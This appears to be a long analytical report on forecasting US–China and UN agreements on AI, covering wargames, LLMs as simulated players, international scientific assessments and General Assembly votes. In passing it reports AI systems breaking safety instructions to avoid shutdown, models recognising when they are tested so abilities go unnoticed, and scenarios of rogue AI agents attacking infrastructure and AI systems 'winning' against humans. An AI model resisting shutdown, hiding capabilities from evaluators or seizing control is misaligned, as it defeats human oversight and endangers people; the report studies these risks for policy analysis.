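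In the Robot Insurgency scenario, an expert briefs the players about a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players ask questions, discuss their options and advise the president on a response. The second move is set one week later. The players learn that AI agents outside human control carried out the attack, spread through networks worldwide and began taking over factories. They decide again, then review their earlier choices in a debrief. Notetakers record what the players disagreed about, what they wanted to know and which tools they lacked.

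Games with opposing teams also need a referee or a rule to decide what each move achieves. In *Red Kraken*, a game that the American think tank CSIS held in July 2026, each side spread a limited number of tokens across ten targets, such as ports and logistics software. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. In games with looser rules, a referee might have to judge whether inspectors would find a hidden data centre, and that judgement could decide whether a treaty survives.

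A game can show which moves people in a role find sensible and why, but not how likely a government is to make them. Suppose all four groups in a series make the same choice. Even if they were a random sample of similar groups, the share of all such groups that would make it could be as low as 47%, because at that rate all four would still make it about 5% of the time. Governments are also a different population from the groups that play. Girven, who works on the RAND series, describes its goal as preparedness, not prediction.

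### When players reach agreements

Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018, is a game about the race to build advanced AI. It typically has four teams, which represent AI companies and governments such as the United States and China, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Its three lead facilitators reviewed 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. In these games, the companies generally raced each other. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

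The facilitators also concluded that good outcomes almost always required coordination between players with strong incentives to compete. This does not establish how often players coordinated. An independent party questioned the facilitators about what they had seen, which is a reasonable way to find recurring patterns but a poor way to count agreements.

The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its scenario and has since run games with other starting assumptions. One player has described two of them. In one, an American government that was competent and very worried about AI, much as in the team's Plan A, led an international agreement to pause development, and humans easily kept control. In the other, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, while the American government and the companies behaved as the players expected in real life. China failed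 to get a pause, and the AI systems won easily.

The player explained that the United States had more computing power and expected to win the race, so China had nothing to offer it. Even Brazil, an economic partner, wouldn't back China's proposal for fear of opposing Washington. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence arrived, which left little time to bargain. Another participant thought China could have got further by playing more aggressively.

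This evidence suggests that an agreement is possible only if the leading country wants one. But the organisers assumed American willingness in the game that ended in a pause, so it shows only what might follow if Washington were willing. The player also thought China would accept almost any American offer to share the benefits. However, Chinese leaders might see such an offer as an attempt to lock in American dominance, as Soviet leaders may have seen the Baruch Plan.

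| Exercise | Runs | Did someone play China? | Agreements on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Typically | No count seems to be public |
| Games by the *AI 2027* team, from one player's account | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4 | No | Players could only recommend one |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | 6 | No | Players could only recommend one |
| RAND Europe and partners | 3 | No | None reported |

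The table doesn't provide a base rate, because most of these exercises had nobody on the other side to accept or refuse a deal, and one success in two games with different assumptions doesn't establish a 50% success rate.

#### What players wanted from other countries

In Robot Insurgency, players' attitude to China depended on who they thought had carried out the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible. Once they learned that AI agents were responsible, all four groups called for cooperation with China and wished a private channel to Beijing already existed.

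Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of Two Moonshots, another scenario in the *Infinite Potential* series. Players learned that China was spending $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and later that an American company claimed to have built it already. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's, while those who put more weight on the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players' beliefs about AI risk therefore mattered more here than in Robot Insurgency, where AI had already attacked everyone.

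*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and then a rival model with equal abilities and few safeguards was released for anyone to download. The officials thought they needed international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. They wanted frameworks that governments could activate quickly, and they debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted partners or also with potential adversaries.

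This is some evidence against the theory that a shock quickly produces a treaty, at least if governments have prepared nothing. It is weak evidence about the following months, which these exercises didn't cover. For example, countries agreed to the convention on notification of nuclear accidents after the Chernobyl reactor had stopped burning, so an exercise that ended during the fire would have missed it.

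### Games with Chinese participants

Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, known as Track 2 dialogues, sometimes include role-play. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), a former senior American official described one exercise in which players represented invented countries such as Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hit the other's plane and killed the pilot, and the weapon's owner blamed an algorithm. The participants quickly saw that a hostile military would not believe this explanation.

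According to the official, the exercise was revealing for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles. The group then worked on standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents. An American participant thought that AI probably wouldn't have reached the agenda of the November 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi without such dialogues. Only Americans gave these accounts, and people who volunteer for unofficial talks have reason to think the talks matter. Even so, forecasters could look for a similar shift from principles to procedures in official talks.

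In May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks but called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In September, US and Chinese experts urged their governments to prepare for a crisis in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves leaders minutes to decide whether the other side has attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). No joint US–China exercise from 2026 seems to be public, although one may have taken place privately.

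A joint exercise would itself be a confidence-building measure. It would be a stronger signal if the officials who run the real incident channel took part, because they could change its procedures afterwards.

### Language models as players

Running a game with officials is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the players with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play eight invented countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

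That experiment had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave a fictional US–China crisis to 214 national security experts and to models simulating teams of experts. The models and the experts broadly agreed but chose significantly different individual actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their behaviour depended on which model the researchers used and whether it decided directly or first wrote out a discussion between the players. The simulated players hardly disagreed in those discussions. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the players' actions.

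This last result is a serious problem for forecasting agreements. Governments change policy when people with different views take office, and a simulation that produces the same result for a pacifist and a sociopath can't show what such a change would do. The models also don't have to face voters or persuade a legislature.

Later studies use newer models. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash through 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, from options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. This design is good for comparing the models with one another, but because no human teams played, it can't show whether any of them behaves like a government.

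*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) covers a crisis over Taiwan in which players choose moves from a fixed menu. An instructor rated the severity of each move, rating sanctions on Chinese Communist Party members low and a complete halt to chip exports high. A menu makes it easy to compare a model's choices with a person's, but it prevents both from inventing compromises, as negotiators often do. For example, a menu written in 1960 might not have included the Partial Test Ban's exemption for underground tests.

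In *Red Kraken*, CSIS is more optimistic about models and concludes that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively. A bipartisan group of members of Congress played the United States, and an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations played China. The agent attacked West Coast ports, then moved on to software the Americans had left undefended.

The agent's moves resembled known Chinese operations, but this is unsurprising because it had been trained on them. A better test would compare its choices with operations outside its training data, or with the choices of Chinese specialists playing the same game. Neither side's moves included an offer to negotiate, so even an excellent imitation of a Chinese cyber commander would be no evidence of how Chinese diplomats would respond to a proposed limit on AI.

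### Are the results valid?

Most players in crisis games have never held the jobs they play. Across the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 7 of the 50 players were current or former senior officials, 10 were current or former government staff and 33 were analysts. One group was all current or former government people, while another had junior analysts as 9 of its 12 players. All four groups wanted a channel to Beijing, so experience doesn't seem to explain that result. The players from government still had no president to answer to, and Smith and colleagues asked them for only light role-play.

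The shared scenario is a more likely explanation. The organisers chose a threat that spread worldwide and no country controlled, which gave the United States and China a common enemy. Different scenarios produce different requests. When RAND players faced a biological threat, they asked for early-warning systems, monitoring of proliferation and better intelligence, according to Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) in the same series. Players also have little freedom to reject a scenario. In its players' brief for a US–China crisis game, the Hoover Institution (2023) asks players to respect the game's structure and rules even where these seem "counterintuitive or unrealistic".

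Low stakes could bias a game's results toward either agreement or war, because players can sign away a national lead in AI without losing an election and order an air strike without killing anyone. These biases do not necessarily cancel out.

Readers also see only some of the games. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by the time RAND published its first report, and the first two reports cover ten of those runs. RAND has been publishing more, and the gap may just be a backlog. But organisers in general have reason to write up the games in which something interesting happened. Games in which players talk for two hours and decide nothing may go unreported, even though they might be the most realistic.

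#### Games as experiments

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, argue for using games as a research method. Running games as experiments answers some of the objections above. Researchers can give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same crisis, for example one where investigators know who caused an incident and one where they don't. Players' inexperience and the low stakes affect both versions, so they can't explain a consistent difference between them. A survey before play, like the one in the Hoover game, lets researchers check whether players' backgrounds or opinions also matter.

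Experiments like these need many groups. Suppose knowing the culprit raises the share of groups proposing a limit on AI from 40% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 97 groups for each version, or nearly 2,000 people in total with ten to a group. If the share rose from 20% to 80%, about ten groups for each version would be enough. Four or six runs can therefore reveal only very large effects, even when the runs are otherwise identical.

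Runs of the same game often aren't identical. Smith and colleagues made small changes to their scenario between runs. RAND staff also revised their "Day After" exercise on information warfare over six runs in 1995, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. Such changes help organisers improve a game but make its runs harder to compare.

Experimenters can also point out that the alternative is often no test at all. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* says that scholars have done little to test claims that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence. That is a good reason to run experiments, but it doesn't resolve the main doubt about them, which is whether a detail that sways analysts in a two-hour game would also sway a president.

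### From games to indicators

The most obvious candidate indicator is a request for a communication channel, which players may make before they accept any limits. At first sight, real events in 2026 fit this order. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi met in September, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

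Other events fit less well. Biden and Xi's 2024 declaration on human control of nuclear weapons, if it counts as a limit, came almost two years before the channel. In September 2026, American and Chinese experts proposed a hotline together with human control over major cyberattacks and restrictions on AI in nuclear systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

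Even a reliable order wouldn't make a request for a channel a useful signal. If nearly every group asks for a channel, including groups that would refuse any limit, the request's likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it was for expert talks in past treaty negotiations. Organisers could measure this by adding a third move in which a Chinese team proposes a limit. They could then compare how many of the groups that accept the limit had asked for a channel earlier with how many of those that refuse it had, as a share of each.

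The importance of identifying the culprit looks like a more promising basis for an indicator. In Robot Insurgency, identifying the culprit decided whether players treated China as an enemy or a partner. A forecaster could watch for an agreed procedure for investigating AI incidents, such as an exchange of technical records or a joint team of experts. This would be harder to fake than a hotline, because each government would have to reveal something about its own systems to the other. The former official in the Track 2 dialogue doubted that either country would let the other lead an investigation into its military, so even a limited procedure would be informative.

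The European exercises suggest looking for texts that governments have drafted before a crisis, with agreed thresholds for using them. Such drafts may be secret, but references to them in official statements would still be evidence, though weaker.

Forecasters can check these ideas against real incidents if they write down their predictions beforehand. For each serious AI incident that affects both countries, they could record how long the governments took to make contact, whether they agreed on the cause, and whether either proposed a limit within the following year. The record should include incidents that led to nothing. If agreement on the cause made no difference to what the governments did next, forecasters should drop it as an indicator, even if it often changed players' minds in the games.

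## International scientific assessments as signals

Two governments that investigate an AI incident together will find it easier to agree on the cause if they already share a basic understanding of what AI systems can do. Two international groups of scientists now publish assessments of those capabilities. Forecasters can look at what the scientists found, whether governments endorse the wording, and whether negotiators later use it. The findings get most of the press coverage but are the least relevant of the three to whether states will reach an agreement.

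### Who writes the reports, and who can change them

The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. More than 30 people write the report, and its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has final responsibility for the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a later draft goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one panel member. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress that the panel gave only technical feedback and the writers decided what to do with it.

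The report is timed to the AI summits. An interim version came out in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. The team also published two short updates between the full editions.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General recommends its 40 members, and the Assembly appoints them to serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes one "non-prescriptive" report a year and may add briefs on single topics, but it can't cover military AI.

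Governments bargained over this mandate. The final text calls for "evidence-based" assessments and "balanced geographic representation", which a June 2025 draft did not (United Nations, 2025). But governments have no say over the panel's findings, which are not subject to UN review or approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July.

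### What the scientists found

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Some harms are already well documented, while others are uncertain but could be severe. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing has since become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

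The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also considers it poorly understood how much AI could help non-state groups cause a pandemic. It found over 40 types of governance instrument but little evidence about whether they work.

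Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait for firm evidence may act too late.

The two reports don't independently confirm each other. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report.

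The findings of an international scientific assessment barely help forecast treaties, even if they are entirely right. The scientists would probably have reached the same conclusions whether or not governments were moving towards a limit on frontier AI, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The findings may still change officials' minds, but that change should then show up in what governments endorse and what their negotiators write. Those steps also carry more political risk. If a government has formally accepted that AI developers can't reliably control their systems, critics will quote that statement whenever it opposes a rule.

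### How the climate panel's wording measures agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two UN bodies set up in 1988, gives governments much more power over the text. Its scientists write long reports and draft a summary for policymakers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line and by consensus, so a single government can block a sentence. The scientists attend and can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters.

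Single words in international scientific assessments can be informative. At a 1995 session in Madrid, delegates discussed a draft sentence about an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to strong claims, and the delegates settled on "discernible". A forecaster could learn from this how much the most reluctant governments were then willing to accept.

Later summaries became steadily more confident that humans had caused most of the recent warming, calling this "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. But the Copenhagen summit failed to produce a binding treaty in 2009, two years after the "very likely" summary. The rising confidence mostly reflected better science, which would have accumulated regardless of what governments wanted.

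The difference between the authors' draft and the approved text is a better measure of politics. In 2014, governments removed figures showing emissions by countries' income level from a summary, though the information stayed in the longer report. At the time, they were arguing over which countries should cut emissions. The Paris Agreement got around that dispute a year later by letting each country set its own target. A forecaster could have correctly identified the obstacle from the deletion, but could not have predicted from it that negotiators would find a way past it.

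Line-by-line approval is slow and lets a few determined governments weaken a clear sentence. The climate panel takes five to seven years to complete a full round of reports, and AI changes too fast for that schedule. The UN panel's July report gave 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Governments could instead approve one page of key findings each year and leave the rest to the scientists, which would preserve most of the political information.

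#### The Geneva summary

Governments approve neither AI report, so forecasters have to use weaker substitutes. One is the co-chairs' summary of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presented its report in July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

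The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, saw "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for cooperation. None of the four is about losing control of AI, which the panel had warned about only days earlier, or about limiting what AI can do.

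That omission probably shows which subjects were easiest to agree on. The omission would be stronger evidence if governments had negotiated the text, but the founding resolution leaves the drafting to the co-chairs. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were more positive, and thought the panel's report had moved the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building into safety and security.

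### Four things to record

**Endorsing states.** The 2025 edition of the safety report listed 30 nominating countries, and the 2026 edition listed 29 after the United States left. The number of countries fell by only 3%, but their combined share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers fell from at least 90% to at most 25%. Forecasters should record both measures. Nominating an adviser is not the same as endorsing the text, since Bengio and colleagues state that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

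According to Bengio, the United States gave feedback on drafts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report but declined to back the final version. Its reasons are unclear. The month before, Trump had ordered a withdrawal from the UN climate panel and dozens of other international bodies, so the decision may have had little to do with AI. Suppose this administration would decline to back the report in 60% of the cases where it later signs a limit on AI, and in 75% of the cases where it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8, which lowers a 5% forecast that it will sign to only 4%.

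The United States also voted against appointing the UN panel, which nonetheless has two American and two Chinese members. Seven months after that vote, the United States agreed to a standing AI dialogue with China. A government's refusal to support a multilateral assessment is therefore a poor guide to whether it will make a bilateral deal.

A forecaster could track confidence language by choosing ten claims, such as "reliable methods of control are lacking", and noting how firmly each edition states them. Changes of scope complicate the comparison. The 2026 safety report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks at the frontier, so a claim's absence doesn't mean the writers changed their minds about it. As long as governments don't approve the text, its wording reflects only how confident scientists are.

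**Citations.** Counting how often resolutions and communiqués mention a report is easy but misleading, because some mentions are routine. The founding resolution requires the UN panel to present its report at the Dialogue, for example, so a UN text that records the presentation shows nothing about agreement. A scale works better:

| Level | What the negotiated text does | Example from another field |
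| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Notes that the report exists | The wording four states wanted at the 2018 climate talks |
| 2 | Welcomes the report | The wording most states wanted there |
| 3 | Repeats a finding as agreed fact | The 2021 Glasgow climate pact, on the emission cuts needed by 2030 |
| 4 | Ties its rules to future assessments | The Montreal Protocol, whose members review its limits at least every four years |

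A 2018 dispute over a climate report shows why endorsement and citation should be recorded separately. That October, governments approved the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary of its report on warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. The final decision welcomed only its "timely completion".

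AI has no clear case above level 2 so far, and nobody seems to have publicly counted the cases at lower levels. National laws have moved further. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants noted that the safety report's three risk categories appear in Chinese AI law, while California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw partly on the same report. A shared vocabulary would make a future reporting duty easier to write, but legislators can borrow categories from a good report without any interest in a treaty.

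### A step towards agreement, or a way to put it off?

Supporters of shared assessments argue that governments can't negotiate until they accept the same basic facts. Fudan University's article *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) credits the panel with moving the debate from competing opinions towards evidence. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, thinks it also removes an excuse for delay. He said at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

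The climate record supports this view less than it first appears to. States adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, each within two years after a major report by the climate panel. If reports came every six years and agreements came at random, all three agreements would fall that soon after a report only about 4% of the time. But the timing wasn't random, because the scientists and diplomats planned around each other's schedules. The Copenhagen summit also came about two years after a major report, and it failed. Expert talks likewise preceded both the successes and the failures among the arms control and environmental treaties examined earlier.

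Sceptics reply that a study is the easiest thing for a government to offer when it doesn't want to commit itself. In 2001 President George W. Bush cited incomplete scientific knowledge among his reasons for opposing the Kyoto Protocol, then announced more research. The UN's arrangements for AI partly fit this pattern. The General Assembly gave the panel's scientists three-year terms but scheduled only one more session of the Dialogue, and it barred the panel from prescribing policy.

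Some of the people closest to the process expect it to produce little binding law. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said in Geneva that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current climate, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026). Bengio didn't expect treaties from the New Delhi summit but thought countries could still coordinate informally, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN process can't bind the United States or China and will be most useful for building shared baselines among other countries.

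The postponement theory does not easily explain the American decision. If backing an assessment let a government stall without giving anything up, the United States could have kept its name on the safety report and promised nothing. Its refusal suggests either that it saw even a non-binding report as a first step towards constraints, or that it wanted less to do with international bodies of any kind. Postponement better explains the behaviour of governments that praise the science and then keep it out of negotiated texts.

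A test is coming in 2027. The founding resolution tells the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in May, to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Governments will have to negotiate that text themselves, unlike the Geneva summary. A forecasting question could read:

> By 31 December 2027, will UN member states accept as fact that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, in a text of common understandings agreed under paragraph 8 of General Assembly resolution 79/325? Noting or welcoming the scientific panel's report is not enough. The UN must publish the text by 31 January 2028. If any state formally rejects the relevant sentence, the answer is no.

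During its session that begins in September 2027, the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. If governments renew the panel but leave its main findings out of the common understandings, the sceptics' view is more likely to be right. If the sentence on control remains and the United States and China both accept it, that would be more useful to a forecaster than several further reports. Even then, a limit on frontier AI would still be several steps away.

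## What United Nations votes on AI reveal

Governments vote on UN General Assembly resolutions about AI, although they don't approve the scientific reports on it. The UN publishes how each state voted, so forecasters can see where almost every country stands on the same text. The counts are easy to misread, because a state's vote also depends on who proposed the text and what it would let the UN do, and a vote is held only if someone asks for one.

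### How a resolution passes

Most drafts go first to one of the Assembly's six main committees, on which all 193 member states sit. The First Committee handles disarmament, and the Second handles economics and development. Drafts that a committee approves go to the plenary, a meeting of the full Assembly, usually in December. Some business skips the committees. For example, the Assembly took up the appointment of its scientific panel on AI directly in plenary, according to a United Nations transcript.

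If no state objects, the Assembly adopts a text without a vote, which diplomats call consensus. Any state can ask for a recorded vote instead, and the UN then lists which states voted yes, voted no or abstained. Most texts need only a simple majority of the yes and no votes, so abstentions and absences don't affect the result.

Countries that object to a resolution can still let it pass by consensus. The General Assembly created the AI panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote and called both bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint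 Inspection Unit Members*. The same US administration was in office both times, so it may well have had the same objection in August.

General Assembly resolutions on AI don't bind states. Computer Weekly notes that Assembly resolutions express an opinion and that only the Security Council's can be binding. Even a unanimous AI resolution therefore belongs on the bottom rung of the ladder of agreements, though it can start talks that lead to stronger agreements. The Assembly does control the UN's own affairs, such as its budget, its expert panels and the conferences it convenes.

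### The AI votes since 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first AI resolution by consensus on 21 March 2024, according to China News Service's *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*. The United States led the drafting. The resolution's most demanding passage, quoted in eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. In July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, also by consensus.

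The other counts below come from Human Rights Watch (2024), the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) and the two UN releases on the panel.

| Date | Subject | Stage | Yes–no–abstain |
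| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI (US-led) | Plenary | Consensus |
| July 2024 | AI capacity-building (Chinese-led) | Plenary | Consensus |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | Plenary | 166–3–15 |
| August 2025 | Creating the scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Plenary | Consensus |
| December 2025 | Military AI | Plenary | 167–5–5 |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | Plenary | 118–9–44 |
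| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | Plenary | 164–6–7 |
| February 2026 | Appointing the scientific panel | Plenary | 117–2–2 |
| October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | First Committee | 163 in favour |
| November 2026 | The UN's role in AI governance (Russian-led) | Second Committee | 79–57–47 |

The panel and the resolution on military AI had similar support among states that voted yes or no, at 98% and 97% respectively. The panel received fewer yes votes, 117 compared with 167, because only 121 states recorded a vote on it, compared with 177 on military AI.

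Comparing a committee vote with a plenary vote is another easy mistake. These are the yes votes on autonomous weapons at each stage:

| Year | First Committee | Plenary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 164 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156 | 164 |
| 2026 | 163 | – |

Support rose by seven between the two committee votes, although comparing the 2026 committee vote with the 2025 plenary vote would suggest that it fell by one. Attendance explains some of these movements. In 2024, five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes in plenary after not doing so in committee, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024).

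The number of AI resolutions is even less useful than the vote counts, because it would include resolutions like the one Tajikistan initiated in August 2026, which made 31 August the International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (International Diplomat, *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution*, 2026).

### What an American no vote means

The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. Its delegation said the new text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI, according to Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The 2025 resolution only urged states to address the issue and established three days of talks. The change fits what Trump has since said about global regulation, but a forecaster who already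 knew his position would learn little from the vote.

The United States has also voted against texts unrelated to AI. In October 2026 it cast the only vote against a First Committee draft on the illicit trade in small arms, which had passed by consensus every year from 2022 to 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). A month later it opposed a draft on sand and dust storms because the text mentioned meetings in Tehran. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that the United States voted against several other development texts that week.

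The resolution on nuclear command is the clearest case of governments voting against a principle they had endorsed. It demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States, Britain and France voted no, though all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, and Biden had affirmed the same principle with Xi in 2024. The three governments may have objected to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals. A forecaster who read the American vote as opposition to human control would have been surprised by the Shenzhen understanding on military AI less than a year later.

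A yes vote from the United States would be much more informative because such votes have become rare. Suppose the United States would vote for a military AI resolution 30% of the time in the years before it accepted a limit on AI, and 5% of the time otherwise. A yes would then have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise the forecast probability that it will accept a limit from 5% to 24%. A no would lower that probability only to 3.7%.

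### The Russian draft of November 2026

In November 2026 the Second Committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution that supported the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue and affirmed the UN's role in coordinating discussion of AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which excluded military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

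Reports differ on how many states abstained. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), which draws on an account by Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gives 42, as does Kommersant. EconoTimes gives 47, citing the UN's press release. That is the better figure for now, though UN press releases carry a warning that they are not an official record. The Secretariat later publishes a list of how each state voted, as it did for the previous session in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). A forecasting question about this vote should name the list that covers it as the source.

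On a simple count, support for the UN's work on AI seems to have fallen sharply. In February, 98% of the yes and no votes were for appointing the panel. In November, only 58% were for a draft supporting it.

The opponents' reasons suggest otherwise. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland complained on behalf of the European Union that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had discussed the substance. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. RAPSI reported that during the negotiations other governments had accused Russia of creating parallel talks, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva Dialogue, and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Russia removed some of the disputed passages. Chumakov said some states objected because they opposed help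 for developing countries and did not want the text to criticise the concentration of technology in a few companies and states.

Many of these opponents had supported the panel in February. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing it, and Cyprus welcomed the appointment on behalf of the 27 EU members and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Norway and Switzerland. If every EU member voted no in November, at least 31 of the 57 opponents had welcomed the panel. Counting those 31 as supporters would raise the panel's support from 58% to 81%.

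Russia's sponsorship probably mattered a great deal. In December 2025, only two states voted against a general resolution on preventing an arms race in space, but 52 voted against one promoting a Russian and Chinese draft treaty on the same subject. A similar number, 57, voted against Russia's AI draft. If they were largely the same states, Russia's sponsorship could explain most of those votes.

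States can also vote yes or abstain for reasons unrelated to the main question. Mexico voted for the Russian draft but asked states to respect the panel's existing mandate. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue. In February, Ukraine supported the panel but abstained on its membership because it distrusted the Russian nominee. It would be better to record each state's explanation beside its vote, and to sort objections into those about AI, the UN's role and the sponsor.

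### Estimating where states stand

Political scientists have a method for separating a state's general position from the details of particular resolutions. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten set it out in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017). They place each state at a point on a line and let the point move from year to year. A state's support for a resolution is then roughly:

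support = *b* × position + chance

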